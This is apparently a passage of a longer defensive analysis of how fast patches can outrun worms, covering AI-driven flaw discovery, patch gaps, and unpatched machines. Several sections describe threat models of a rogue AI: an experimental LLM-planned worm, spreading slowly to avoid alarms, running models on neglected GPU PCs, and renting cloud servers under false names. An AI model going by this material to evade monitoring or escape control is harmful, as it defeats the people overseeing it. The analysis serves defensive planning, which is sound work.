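Against an intruder that doubles daily, a vendor that takes two weeks on average to patch machines loses fewer than one in fifty of them, while a vendor that takes a month loses more than a third. The short formula is close for the first row and a little high for the second, where it gives 2.2%. For the third row it gives more infected machines than exist, so that row needs the full equation.

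A small share of slow machines can greatly increase an infection's growth. As long as few machines are infected, the exponent is *b* multiplied by the average wait, however the individual waits vary. Suppose that infections double daily, 90% of machines get the patch after a day on average, and the other 10% take 100 days. The average wait is then about 11 days, and the infection grows about 1,900-fold. If every machine took a day, the infection would only double. A vendor whose patches already reach most machines quickly therefore gains far more from speeding up the slow ones than from making the quick ones quicker.

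People can do little against a worm as fast as Slammer. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports at least 75,000 infected machines. The worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Within about three minutes, infected machines were together making 55 million attempts per second to infect others, and growth slowed only because they had used up much of the available bandwidth. Administrators at many sites responded quickly and began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

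Before the flaw that Slammer exploited became public, Microsoft had released a patch for it, and the worm infected machines whose administrators hadn't installed that patch. The model can represent this through the starting share *s₀*. If the vendor has patched half of the machines before the attack, half of the worm's attempts fail from the start, and the exponent becomes *b*/(2*m*). In the worst row of the table, this cuts the final infected share from 36% of all machines to 1.6%. Routine patching before an attack may therefore help more than any improvement in emergency patching speed, at least for flaws that somebody has already found.

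### The cost of starting late

Before the vendor can send a patch, someone has to notice the attack, find the flaw, write the fix and test it. If this takes a time *T*, the intruder has already multiplied by *e^(bT)* when patching starts. The final share becomes

*I ≈ i₀ × e^(bT) × e^(b/m)*

Against an intruder that doubles daily, a three-day delay multiplies the losses by eight, which raises the figure in the first row of the table from 0.015% to 0.12%. In the second row, the worm begins to run out of clean machines, so the proportional increase is smaller, from 1.8% to about 8%. Against Slammer, a delay of one minute would multiply the number of infected machines by about 130.

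The staged rollouts that vendors adopted after the CrowdStrike outage give an intruder more time to spread. If the intruder is slow and still rare, a three-day delay lets it compromise about one extra machine in a thousand, which seems acceptable to avoid crashing the rest. If the number of compromised machines doubles every hour, the same delay loses nearly all of them. An AI running the update channel would need to estimate the doubling time before deciding how much testing to skip, and early in an attack that estimate will be poor.

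Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, studied a more detailed system in which dedicated servers pass along an alert about the worm, and each alerted server filters out the worm's traffic and sends patches to the computers in its part of the network. The number of machines eventually infected still grows approximately exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate. The number of servers matters much less, because the patching rate needed to keep losses below a given limit grows only with its logarithm. A system with a million servers would have to patch at most about twice as fast as one with a thousand.

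An earlier version of the work concluded that automatic patching is feasible if something limits how fast infected machines can scan for targets. *On the race of worms, alerts, and patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2008), the later version, is less optimistic. It stresses that even "dumb" worms, which choose addresses at random, require very fast patching, which leaves little time to distribute, check and install patches.

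A vendor can also slow the infection itself. Under the scanning condition, only the ratio *b/m* affects the outcome, so halving the infection rate helps as much as doubling the patching rate. Infected machines tend to open new connections unusually fast. Software called a *virus throttle* limits that rate, which slows the worm and hardly affects ordinary use. A security agent could impose such a limit within minutes, long before anyone has written a patch. It could also cut infected machines off from the network, if the agent still works on them.

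### Patch servers against patches that spread

The model so far lets the vendor patch a constant fraction of the remaining machines per day, however many there are. A vendor with a few overloaded servers can't do that. In *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, Shakkottai and Srikant compared a fixed set of servers that sends out patches at a constant rate with a peer-to-peer system in which each patched machine passes the patch on to others.

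One model of the Code Red outbreak starts with 360,000 vulnerable machines, 25 of them infected. Based on measurements of the real worm, it assumes that owners patched about 7,800 machines every 33 minutes. At that rate, infections peak at about 230,000 machines, and the worm takes about 25 hours to disappear. Adding servers would hardly help, because the number of infected machines doubles about every half hour, and patching at a constant rate barely slows that growth until most of the damage is done.

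With peer-to-peer distribution, the number of patched machines also grows exponentially. The outcome then depends on γ, the patch's speed of spread divided by the worm's. If the two speeds are equal, the infection peaks at about 110,000 machines and ends in about 14 hours. If the patch spreads twice as fast, the infection peaks at about 1,800 machines and ends in a little over five hours. The improvement is this large because a patch spreading γ times as fast as the worm reaches all *N* machines in the time the worm needs to reach roughly *N^(1/γ)* of them. This is the square root of *N* for γ = 2 and the cube root for γ = 3.

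These results are too favourable because in Shakkottai and Srikant's model a patch also cleans an infected machine. If patches protect clean machines but don't clean infected ones, a calculation like the earlier one gives the final number infected as the starting number multiplied by (*P/P₀*)^(1/γ), where *P₀* and *P* are the numbers of patched machines at the start and the end. With γ = 2 and their starting values of 25 infected and 10 patched machines, about 4,700 machines, or 1.3% of the total, end up infected. This is still a small fraction of the number infected when the patches come from a fixed set of servers.

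The case against fixed servers, however, looks too harsh, because a vendor with a large delivery network can deliver patches about as fast as machines request them. The slow patching in 2001 may have had more to do with people than with servers, since Windows users mostly had to fetch updates by hand before 2004. By January 2006, about 150 million internet addresses requested new patches from Microsoft's update servers over three days, about 80% of them on the first day, according to *Planet Scale Software Updates* by Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues.

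Peer-to-peer distribution is still useful where bandwidth is scarce. A Dutch university used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to send 22 terabytes of updates to 6,500 PCs in four hours and retired 20 of its servers, according to Microsoft's *Dropping 22TB of patches on 6,500 PCs in 4 hours*. A signature protects the patch from tampering in transit, but a machine that requests a patch from unknown peers reveals that it lacks it, and some of those peers may be infected. Against an intelligent attacker, it would be safer to pass patches only between machines that the vendor has reason to think clean.

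### Why a channel can outrun a worm

White worms, which spread exponentially like malicious worms but protect the machines they reach, are usually illegal and do little against a malicious worm with a head start. Weaver and Ellis simulated 300,000 vulnerable machines and a malicious worm that tried 200 addresses per second from each machine it infected. They then released an equally fast white worm from a single machine. It made almost no difference if the malicious worm had already reached 0.1% of the machines or more. When released at 0.01%, it saved under 3% of the machines in the median of 100 runs.

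That figure follows from the worms' starting sizes. At 0.01%, the malicious worm holds 30 machines and the white worm holds one. Both grow at the same rate and compete for the same vulnerable machines, so the ratio stays at about 30 to 1 until none are left, and the white worm ends up with roughly a thirtieth of them. At the simulation's scanning speed, the malicious worm reaches 30 machines in about four minutes, so a defender would have to detect it, write the white worm and release it within that time to save even a thirtieth. A white worm released at the same moment as the malicious one would be expected to save half. Making the white worm faster gives no lasting advantage, because the attacker can copy the improvements.

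Weaver and Ellis argued that a vendor's update channel can beat any worm because it doesn't have to search for its targets. The Slammer worm had to find about 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, so only about one attempt in 57,000 could succeed. A vendor already has a list of its customers' machines, or at least hears from them regularly. It can open connections to them before any emergency, and on networks that support *multicast* it can send one copy of an update to many machines.

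How much of this advantage a vendor has depends on whether its servers or its users' machines initiate contact. In 2006, a Windows PC checked for updates every 18 to 22 hours, so an always-connected machine learned of a new patch after about ten hours on average. That would have been just about fast enough to limit Code Red to a few percent of the machines. Gkantsidis and colleagues found that only about 20% of machines were always online. The others were safe while switched off, but when their owners turned them on after a long break, they waited five to ten minutes before checking for updates. That was long enough for several attacks at Slammer's peak, when an average internet address received one about every 80 seconds.

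Windows PCs still check for updates only at intervals, whereas security agents can receive content updates within minutes, so agents can respond faster to an attack. Against the fastest attackers, it is probably best to send a short emergency instruction over the agent's open connection, such as one to close the vulnerable service, and then roll out the full patch more slowly. The instruction needs no restart and is easier to reverse than a patch if it turns out to be wrong.

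### Attackers who don't fit the model

Every machine in the model has the same single flaw, and the vendor has a fix for it. An attacker who uses a flaw nobody else knows about faces no patching until someone discovers the flaw, so the delay *T* may be weeks. A vendor can shorten the delay by blocking the attacker's route while engineers work on the patch, but only once it knows the route.

An AI need not depend on one flaw either. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm that uses a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine it reaches. It runs the model on captured machines with suitable graphics processors, so it doesn't rely on an outside AI service that a company could switch off. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. It also used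 public advisories to exploit three flaws disclosed after its language model's training had ended.

That is between four and five doublings in a week, or very roughly one every day and a half, which makes this worm thousands of times slower than Slammer. The vendor would have days to respond. But the researchers had filled the network with common weaknesses, so real networks should be harder to spread through. They also used a small model and deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so a rogue AI with better models could spread considerably faster and be harder to detect. The experiment is good evidence that such worms are possible, but only weak evidence of how fast they would spread on real networks.

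Whether patches can beat the worm depends more on its ability to adapt than on its present speed. If the worm can enter a machine through any of five flaws, the machine is safe only when all five are fixed. Suppose each fix arrives independently after 14 days on average. The last one then arrives after about 32 days on average, which more than doubles the exponent. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic because vendors usually bundle their fixes, but fixes for different companies' products do arrive separately. Patching remains useful, as do measures that don't depend on a particular flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists dividing a network into separate parts, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords among the measures that still interrupt the worm's spread.

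Random targeting is another simplification. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) estimates that a worm could infect nearly all vulnerable machines within tens of seconds if its author had listed them beforehand. A patch would protect a machine only if it was already installed. An attacker who wants one particular company doesn't need speed at all, and the final infected share is then a very poor measure of the danger.

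People also install patches less evenly than the equations imply. Some postpone a restart for weeks, and some companies test each update first. Both delays lengthen the average wait in the exponent. If some owners never install the patch, a worm can keep trying until it has found nearly all of their machines.

Secrecy may be the attacker's greatest advantage. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a cleverer worm than Slammer could have stopped scanning after ten minutes and lain dormant on the 75,000 machines it had infected, and that identifying the attack might then have taken hours or days. A rogue AI could spread too slowly to set off any alarm, then attack openly from many more machines. In the table, a ratio of 5 limited the losses to 0.015%. If the AI secretly holds 1% of the machines when the race begins, 31% end up infected at the same ratio.

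Detecting a worm while it is still rare requires monitoring many machines. Shakkottai and Srikant calculated that in their Code Red example, detecting the worm within about an hour and a half would mean monitoring about 28,000 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines. They doubted that anyone could do this across the internet without cooperation from network operators or the machines' owners. Large security companies now have that cooperation, since customers install their agents for this purpose. But the calculation assumes that the worm reveals itself by scanning at random, and an AI that chose its targets carefully might not touch a monitored machine until it was ready.

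## How fast do fixes reach machines now that AI finds the flaws?

A PC remains exposed to a flaw in a program until somebody finds the flaw, engineers write and test a fix, the vendor releases the fix, and the PC installs it. AI has greatly shortened the search for flaws, at least at the largest vendors, and has probably made fixes quicker to write. It has done much less to speed up release and installation. Microsoft still releases most Windows fixes once a month, and many companies then take weeks to install them.

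Installing fixes slowly is more dangerous than it used to be, because AI can also help an attacker turn a released fix into an attack. That attack works on any machine still in its *patch gap*, the time between a fix's release and its installation on that machine.

### Finding flaws

MDASH, the AI system that searches Windows for flaws, divides the work among more than 100 agents, each specialising in one kind of flaw, according to OKdiario's *Más de 1.100 fallos en un solo parche de Windows* (2026). Microsoft built separate cloud infrastructure to run MDASH on all of Windows, and the system uses models from other companies, according to Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026).

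One of the flaws MDASH found was in the part of Windows that handles internet traffic. Windows could free a piece of memory while other code was still using it, and an attacker could exploit this remotely by sending network packets. Windows Latest (2026) describes MDASH as particularly useful for flaws like this, which are spread over several functions or files. A human reviewer who reads one file at a time may see nothing wrong.

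Microsoft's monthly fixes rose steeply in the middle of 2026. These figures come from IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the news site BleepingComputer:

| Month | Flaws fixed in 2025 | Flaws fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,093 |

The last figure leaves out 142 flaws in the Edge browser, which the Chinese report includes for November but apparently not for earlier months. Before June, no month of 2026 had more than 165 fixes. From January to November, Microsoft fixed about 5,300 flaws, nearly five times as many as in the same months of 2025.

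Other counts of Microsoft's flaws differ. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) lists 621 for July, while a news report quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft's Patching* (2026) gives 570. Some counts include flaws in online services, which Microsoft repairs on its own servers without customers doing anything. Including browser flaws makes an even bigger difference. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) gives a total of 200 for June and notes that this excludes another 360 browser flaws. The number has multiplied in all of the counts.

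The same thing is happening at other companies. Google released more than 900 security fixes in June, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and one version of Chrome in November contained 213. Windows Latest reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos found 271 verified flaws in Firefox.

Most of the flaws were presumably there already, and attackers could have found them first, so these numbers don't mean that Windows has become less safe. They also don't show how many flaws remain. The count fell in August, then more than doubled before falling again in November, so one lower month is poor evidence that the AI is running out of flaws to find. Schneier, a well-known writer on security, expects the number to keep rising as the models improve.

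### Writing and testing the fix

Besides drafting fixes, AI helps Microsoft's engineers understand why a program fails and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in Windows. It also picks the regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Microsoft is developing tools that would write and check a fix from start to finish, with people still reviewing the code.

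Microsoft's account contains no timings, so the best evidence is indirect. In October 2026 the company fixed eight times as many flaws as in October 2025. It is unlikely to have eight times as many engineers, so each fix probably takes less work than before.

Less work per fix doesn't necessarily mean a shorter wait. In any queue whose length is roughly steady, the average wait follows from a formula known as Little's law:

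*average wait = flaws waiting ÷ flaws fixed per month*

Suppose 2,000 known flaws (an invented number) are waiting to be fixed and Microsoft fixes 1,000 a month. The average flaw waits two months. If better AI doubles the queue while the engineers keep the same pace, the average wait becomes four months, even though Microsoft is still fixing flaws in record numbers. A long queue is also dangerous because anyone who stole the list would have many exploitable flaws in Windows, and a rogue AI inside the company could use the list with little need to search for flaws itself.

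Testing is harder to speed up, because Microsoft has to find out how a fix behaves alongside other companies' programs. It tries updates on a range of test systems and in a validation programme before general release. Problems still get through. After an Office update in June, code that the security company Check Point inserts into Office locked up, and some customers' Office programs froze or crashed. Check Point had to repair its product. An AI could run far more tests overnight than a human team, but only on software combinations someone has thought to include.

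### Waiting for Tuesday

Microsoft releases its main security updates on the second Tuesday of each month. Except in emergencies, a fix finished on a random day waits an average of about 15 days for release, however quickly an AI drafted it.

There is a reasonable case for releasing fixes monthly, because companies can plan their tests and restarts around a known date and attackers can't study a fix that Microsoft hasn't released. If nobody else knows about the flaw, a two-week delay does very little harm. But if an attacker has found it too, every machine is exposed for those two weeks and no owner can do anything about it. As more attackers use AI to search for flaws, this happens more often, which weakens the case for a monthly schedule.

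In July, Adobe began releasing updates twice a month and gave AI as a reason. The new schedule cuts the average wait for a finished fix to about a week. Krebs on Security lists Cisco, Mozilla and Oracle among the companies that now release updates more often. Google is faster still. A week after releasing a Chrome version with 213 fixes, it released another that fixed nine more flaws, including one that attackers had already found, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

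Microsoft also shares information with antivirus companies through a partner programme, so they can have protection ready when an update comes out. A security agent may then block an attack on a PC that hasn't installed the fix. This helps most when the agent recognises the attack by its behaviour, because an AI can easily write many versions of the same program.

### Installing it

On 5 November Microsoft published figures on how long companies take to install updates, based on diagnostic data from a sample of companies in August. Two weeks after an update came out, fewer than half of their devices had installed it. After four weeks, about one in four still hadn't. OKdiario, which reported both figures, points out that Microsoft didn't give the sample size, so the figures may not hold for companies in general.

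Both figures fit a pattern in which half of the remaining machines install the update every two weeks. That makes the average wait 14 ÷ ln 2, or about 20 days. In the race model's example of a worm that doubles daily, about 15% of the machines would be lost at that pace. The real average is probably longer than 20 days, because some of the machines still not updated after four weeks may never have been updated.

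Microsoft has been asking companies to update much faster than this. In April, *Protect your estate* (AriaUpdated, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog for IT staff, noted that companies had often allowed themselves 14 or 28 days. Microsoft now calls a device current if it has the update within three days, exposed if it still lacks it between three and seven days, and critical after a week. By that standard, more than half of the devices in the August sample were critical for at least a week. Microsoft's July advice to defer updates for less than three days evidently had little effect by August, though some of the companies may not have seen it yet.

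Office PCs are among the faster machines. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* gives Microsoft's own medians, meaning the time by which half of the vulnerabilities are patched:

| Type of machine or program | Median time to patch |
|---|---|
| Windows workstations | About two weeks |
| Windows servers | More than a month |
| Linux servers and macOS applications | Can exceed 10 weeks |
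| Network appliances | Can exceed a year |

The order is unfortunate for defenders because a server usually holds more data than a desktop, and a network appliance such as a firewall often faces the internet directly and can reach everything behind it. Administrators know this, but they can't restart a busy server in the middle of the day, and an appliance that fails may cut off a whole office.

Home users get updates sooner, but it is hard to say by how much. Windows Latest says that home PCs nearly always install the monthly update automatically, but gives no figure, and Microsoft's November post covers only companies. Browsers usually update even faster, but people with many tabs open may put off the restart for days.

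Phones also usually update themselves, but owners may not notice when they don't. In November Apple fixed at least nine flaws outside its usual schedule, including one that could let an attacker join a group chat and read its messages. It provided the fix for iOS 18 as well as the current iOS 27, which helps people whose phones can't run the newer system. Lee Neely, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, still advised people to check that each Apple device had received the fix.

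Companies have some good reasons to be slow. Updates break things, and an update with a thousand fixes has more chances to do so than one with a hundred. In July Krebs on Security suggested that ordinary users might be wise to wait a few days before installing that month's very large update, which was nearly the opposite of Microsoft's advice. Waiting makes sense for one person, who can let others discover the problems, but it only works if some people install the update right away.

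A PC gets all the fixes in one package with one restart, so their number matters less for installation than one might expect. Companies can't install the important fixes first, so Microsoft advises them to choose which machines to update first, starting with those exposed to the internet and those that control logins.

Installing updates late is more dangerous now that each update fixes more flaws. A PC that had not installed October's update was missing more than 1,100 fixes for Windows alone. In October of the previous year, Microsoft fixed 172 flaws across all its products. The patch gap may be no longer than before, but an unpatched machine now has many more publicly known flaws.

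### From a fix to an attack

Attackers can learn where a flaw was by comparing the fixed version of a program with the old one. If the new version rejects messages above a certain length, for example, the old version probably mishandled long messages. This comparison used to take an expert a lot of tedious work, because an update contains many changes and most have nothing to do with the flaw.

In June Anthropic published an experiment that measured how well an AI could turn patched flaws into attacks. According to OKdiario, the researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft had patched in January and February, but not the source code. Within six hours the model had written programs that used 18 of the flaws to crash the machine, at a cost of about $2,200. It then produced eight complete attacks that took full control of the machine, the last of them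 17.8 hours after the start. The total cost was about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 for each complete attack.

At the pace of the August sample, about 96% of company machines would still lack the update after 17.8 hours. Even the default schedule of Windows Autopatch is far slower than the model, with most machines getting the update after about 7 days and the forced restart coming on day 11.

The experiment left out much of what a real attack requires. The model worked on a minimal virtual machine with no network connection, and it attacked flaws that are useful only to someone already inside the computer. The researchers didn't test whether it could choose targets, get its program onto them or avoid a security agent, and they acknowledged that a real campaign would need more work. The $2,000 therefore doesn't cover the full cost of breaking into a company. But an intruder with limited access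 to one office PC needs this kind of attack to take full control of it, and a rogue AI could reuse the same attack on every unpatched machine it reached.

Data on real attacks is less dramatic. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that attackers exploited 23.4% of vulnerabilities within 24 hours of publication. That figure must cover only vulnerabilities that were exploited at all, since Microsoft has linked only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 vulnerabilities disclosed since 1999 to real attacks. The median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers seem to exploit a minority of these flaws almost immediately and a larger number months later. A company that patches within two weeks is therefore ahead of most attacks but has little protection against the fastest quarter.

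The surge in fixes has not yet brought a similar rise in known attacks. Microsoft had marked 21 of the year's flaws as exploited by 30 November, compared with 23 in 2025, according to *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a count by the small firm KBY Technologies. By the time of Krebs on Security's November report, the US government had added only 217 vulnerabilities across all vendors to its list of known exploited ones, out of about 95,000 published during the year.

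Microsoft's marks are a poor measure of attacks after a release, however, because they mainly record attacks the company already knows about when the update comes out. Rapid7 noted that several flaws Microsoft patched in May appeared on the government's list within days, although Microsoft knew of no attacks on them when it released the patches. Attacks based on released fixes could therefore rise while the number of marked flaws stays almost the same.

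Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys details of flaws from researchers, said in September that he had not yet seen active attacks increase to match the increase in discoveries, according to CyberScoop. *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) reports him saying that attackers were using fewer unknown flaws but were not necessarily attacking less. He attributed this to AI being better at working backwards from a patch than at finding new flaws in software whose source code is secret. This is one expert's reading of a few months of data, but it agrees with what Anthropic's experiment found in the laboratory.

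### Who gains from faster discovery?

Once a flaw has a fix, AI mostly helps attackers, who are just starting their work and can use AI to do a large part of it in a day. Defenders only have to install the fix, and a more capable model does little to get a hospital, for example, to restart its servers.

The vendor has the advantage with flaws that nobody has found yet. Microsoft can search its own source code, while most attackers have only the finished program. It can also remove a flaw from a billion PCs, whereas an attacker who finds the same flaw has to keep it secret to use it for long. Schneier calls this year's record numbers a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers, and for this kind of flaw he is probably right. The advantage is smaller for open-source programs, because attackers can read the code too and many of these programs depend on a few volunteers to write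 the fixes.

How much a vendor's search protects users depends on how many of the same flaws an attacker would find. If the vendor's AI finds 100 flaws in a program, the attacker's AI finds 100, and 20 are on both lists, the vendor's fixes remove only a fifth of the flaws the attacker found. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, 100 × 100 ÷ 20, or 500. Statisticians estimate animal populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second. If both sides use similar models, their lists will probably overlap more, and the vendor's fixes will remove more of the flaws the attacker found. A rogue AI much more capable than the vendor's models would be a serious problem, since it could find flaws that the vendor's search had missed.

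Finding and fixing a flaw can even leave an owner worse off if they are slow to install the fix. Suppose an office PC will stay in use for five years, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker will independently discover a particular flaw and use it on that PC. Leaving the flaw alone then carries a risk of about 5%. Suppose that once Microsoft releases a fix, each day without it adds a risk of 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their being exact. An owner who installs the fix after three days has a risk of 0.3%, which rises to 2% after 20 days. An owner who takes more than 50 days would have been better off if the flaw had been left alone.

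If AI makes attackers more likely to find the flaw by themselves, the vendor has a stronger reason to find it first. If AI also helps them exploit the flaw sooner after a fix is released, the owner has less time to install the fix. With a daily risk of 0.5%, the break-even point in the example falls from 50 days to 10, below the median for a Windows workstation.

A vendor can't avoid this by keeping the flaws it finds secret, because attackers with good models will find some of them anyway. It can shorten the gap with hotpatches and protect machines in the meantime with tools such as vulnerability shielding. Both methods work best on PCs that already have a security agent and a responsible administrator. Krebs on Security quotes Chris Goettl, an executive at the software company Ivanti, as saying that 44% of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in 2026 were in internet-facing network devices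 and remote management tools. Network appliances can also go more than a year without a patch, so faster discovery has probably left many of their owners worse off.

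## Which machines lie beyond any vendor's reach?

Microsoft's Windows 10 security update of 14 July 2026 applied only to certain long-term editions and to PCs in the Extended Security Updates programme, according to *July 14, 2026—KB5099539 (OS Builds 19045.7548 and 19044.7548)* (2026). Ordinary support for Windows 10 had ended in October 2025, so a family whose PC was outside the programme got none of the fixes, and the patch gap on that machine never closes.

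Microsoft can still reach most of these Windows 10 PCs. Owners can join the Extended Security Updates programme until it ends on 12 October 2027. It costs $30 for up to ten PCs, or nothing if the owner backs up their settings to a Microsoft account, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft gives Windows 10 users an unexpected extra year* (2026). PCs outside the programme can no longer pause updates, and some have installed Windows 11 without their owners intending it, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 10 support quietly extended until Oct 2027* (2026). A channel that can deliver a new operating system could presumably deliver a patch too. Microsoft withholds the patches for commercial reasons, but it has made exceptions, such as the free Windows XP patch it released during the WannaCry outbreak in May 2017, three years after ending support.

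### Counting the Windows 10 PCs

StatCounter, which bases its figures on website visits, estimated that Windows 10 ran on 27.77% of PCs in September 2026, down from 43.78% a year earlier (CNews, *Microsoft «убила» Windows 10, чтобы озолотиться на Windows 11*, 2026). Microsoft counts 1.6 billion active Windows PCs, so that share would be about 440 million machines (Windows Latest, *Windows 10 usage*, 2026). Windows Latest distrusts StatCounter's figures for Windows versions, but HP's finance chief gave a similar figure of about 30% for PCs HP has sold.

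Companies have moved off Windows 10 faster than that. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) reports that Lansweeper, which makes software for inventorying devices, found Windows 10 on 16.9% of its customers' Windows machines.

Reports differ on how many of those machines still get patches. Windows Latest takes Lansweeper's data to mean that 14% of all business PCs are Windows 10 machines that still get them. Since 16.9% of business PCs run Windows 10, that would leave only about 3% exposed. The Register, as quoted in Slashdot's *Windows 10 Still Being Used, Often Unpatched and Insecure*, says that 14% of the Windows 10 machines have the extended updates, which would leave about 14.5% of all business PCs without them. The Register's reading is more likely to be right, because it had interviewed someone at Lansweeper.

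Sources also disagree about how many of these PCs could move to Windows 11. Libeer says only 2.8% of Windows 10 business machines have unsuitable hardware. But Sims, citing figures from Dell in *Windows 10's free security updates now extend to October 2027*, says that hundreds of millions of PCs couldn't meet the requirements at the end of 2025. Home PCs probably account for much of the difference. Their owners could still turn to another company, 0patch, which has promised its own Windows 10 patches until 2030.

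Each Windows 11 fix makes PCs still running Windows 10 easier to attack, because the two systems share a lot of code and attackers can use the fix to find the same flaw in Windows 10.

### Cameras, routers and factory machines

Much of the software in internet-connected appliances has no security team maintaining it, and some of it can't be patched, according to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. The maker of a cheap camera may no longer exist, or may never have built a way to update the device's software.

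In May 2025 American prosecutors charged four men with selling access to hijacked home routers, many of them models that their makers had stopped updating. Customers paid between $9.95 and $110 a month to send their traffic through a stranger's home connection, and prosecutors believed the operators had earned more than $46 million.

An internet provider can update some routers itself. When an attack knocked out the routers of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in November 2016, the company filtered the hostile traffic and distributed new firmware. But a provider can usually update only the models it supplied, and someone still has to write the firmware.

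Factories and hospitals often have to wait for an equipment maker's approval before updating, and many medical devices and industrial systems still have no version certified for Windows 11. Libeer cites a 2026 survey of European industrial operators by the security company TXOne, in which six in ten said that at least half of their industrial systems ran old versions of Windows. Many operators keep such systems off the internet, which hinders a rogue AI as well as the vendor. The isolation is imperfect because technicians bring in laptops and USB sticks. In the same survey, 43% reported a security incident on their old systems within the past year.

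Owners who have switched updates off are the hardest group to count, because a vendor can't always tell from its server records whether a PC has updates disabled, is sitting unused or failed to install an update.

Some governments keep foreign vendors out. The United States banned Kaspersky, and in 2019 China reportedly ordered its government offices to replace foreign computers and software within three years. France plans to move 2.5 million government workstations from Windows to Linux, according to Sims. Microsoft can't reach these machines, but a domestic supplier will still update them. If an American company's defensive AI found a flaw in their software, the company could protect them only by telling that supplier, and in a crisis the two governments might be unwilling to share such information.

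### What a rogue AI could do with them

Few of these machines could run a large AI model. The memory a model needs, in gigabytes, is roughly its parameter count in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At four bits, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 16 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card, while one with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB.

In November 2026, 2.32% of the gaming PCs in a survey by Steam, a game shop, had 24 GB of graphics memory, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). The share had been 5.4% a month earlier, and people can't have replaced their cards that quickly, so the sample must have changed and the figure is rough. Applied to the 132 million monthly users Steam reported in 2021, it gives about three million PCs. A fifth of the surveyed PCs ran Windows 10, though the share was probably lower among those with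 the best cards. A rogue AI might therefore find several hundred thousand neglected PCs that could each run a medium-sized model.

A larger model spread across several such PCs would run slowly. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 21 of these cards, and each word fragment it wrote would pass through all of them in turn. If each step over the internet took 30 milliseconds, a fragment would take 0.63 seconds and a thousand fragments more than ten minutes. The PCs could work on many texts at once, so they might be useful for work that isn't urgent, such as searching code for flaws, but they would be poorly suited to directing a fast attack.

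| Machines | Running AI models | Other uses | Who could still change them lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 10 PCs without patches | Small models; medium ones on the best gaming PCs | Hiding, relaying traffic, attacking | Microsoft, or another company the owner chooses |
| Old routers and cameras | No | Relaying traffic, flooding targets, watching a household | The owner; sometimes the internet provider |
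| PCs with updates switched off | As for other PCs | As for other PCs | The owner, or a security company whose agent is installed |
| Isolated industrial systems | Hardly ever | Physical damage | The operator and the equipment's maker |
| Machines in countries with their own vendors | Yes, in data centres | All of these | Domestic vendors and the government |

Defending computers through their vendors works only if the machines left unprotected are too few or too unimportant to give a rogue AI what it needs. This seems roughly true of home and office devices if the AI needs them to run models. It is false if the AI needs machines to hide and relay traffic, since a few thousand old routers are enough for a profitable criminal business. For physical damage, even one unprotected controller at a water plant may be enough.

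### Who can act on a rented server?

A rogue AI would most want servers with many graphics processors, and most of these servers get no automatic updates from a software vendor. When a company rents a virtual server from Amazon, Amazon maintains the building, the physical machine and the program that divides it among customers, while the customer maintains the operating system and everything on it. Amazon calls this the "shared responsibility model", and Microsoft and Google have similar arrangements. If a customer neglects a server for two years, its operating system may be two years out of date even though the provider has maintained the hardware.

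A cloud provider can still turn off a customer's server. Amazon's customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately if their use of the service poses a security risk to Amazon or anyone else. That power is stronger than anything in a Windows licence, and it is enough to stop an AI running on Amazon's servers. But Amazon designed its newer servers so that its own staff can't log in to them or read the data a customer has in memory. A defensive AI at Amazon would have to identify a stolen model from external signs such as network traffic and billing, which look much the same when a customer runs a model of their own.

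A rogue AI might also rent the server under a false name and pay on time, leaving no break-in to detect and no owner to warn. The provider would have to notice that the customer's identity was false, which is closer to a bank's checks for money laundering than to patching.

Some servers are exposed even though their software is current. Ray, a free program that spreads AI work over many machines, for a long time ran jobs for anyone who could connect to it. Its makers considered this acceptable because they expected it to be used only on closed networks. Many users put it on the open internet, and in 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were using these servers to mine cryptocurrency. Ray's makers disputed that the open access was a flaw, so there would have been no patch to deliver through an update channel.

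### Inoculating devices through their own flaws

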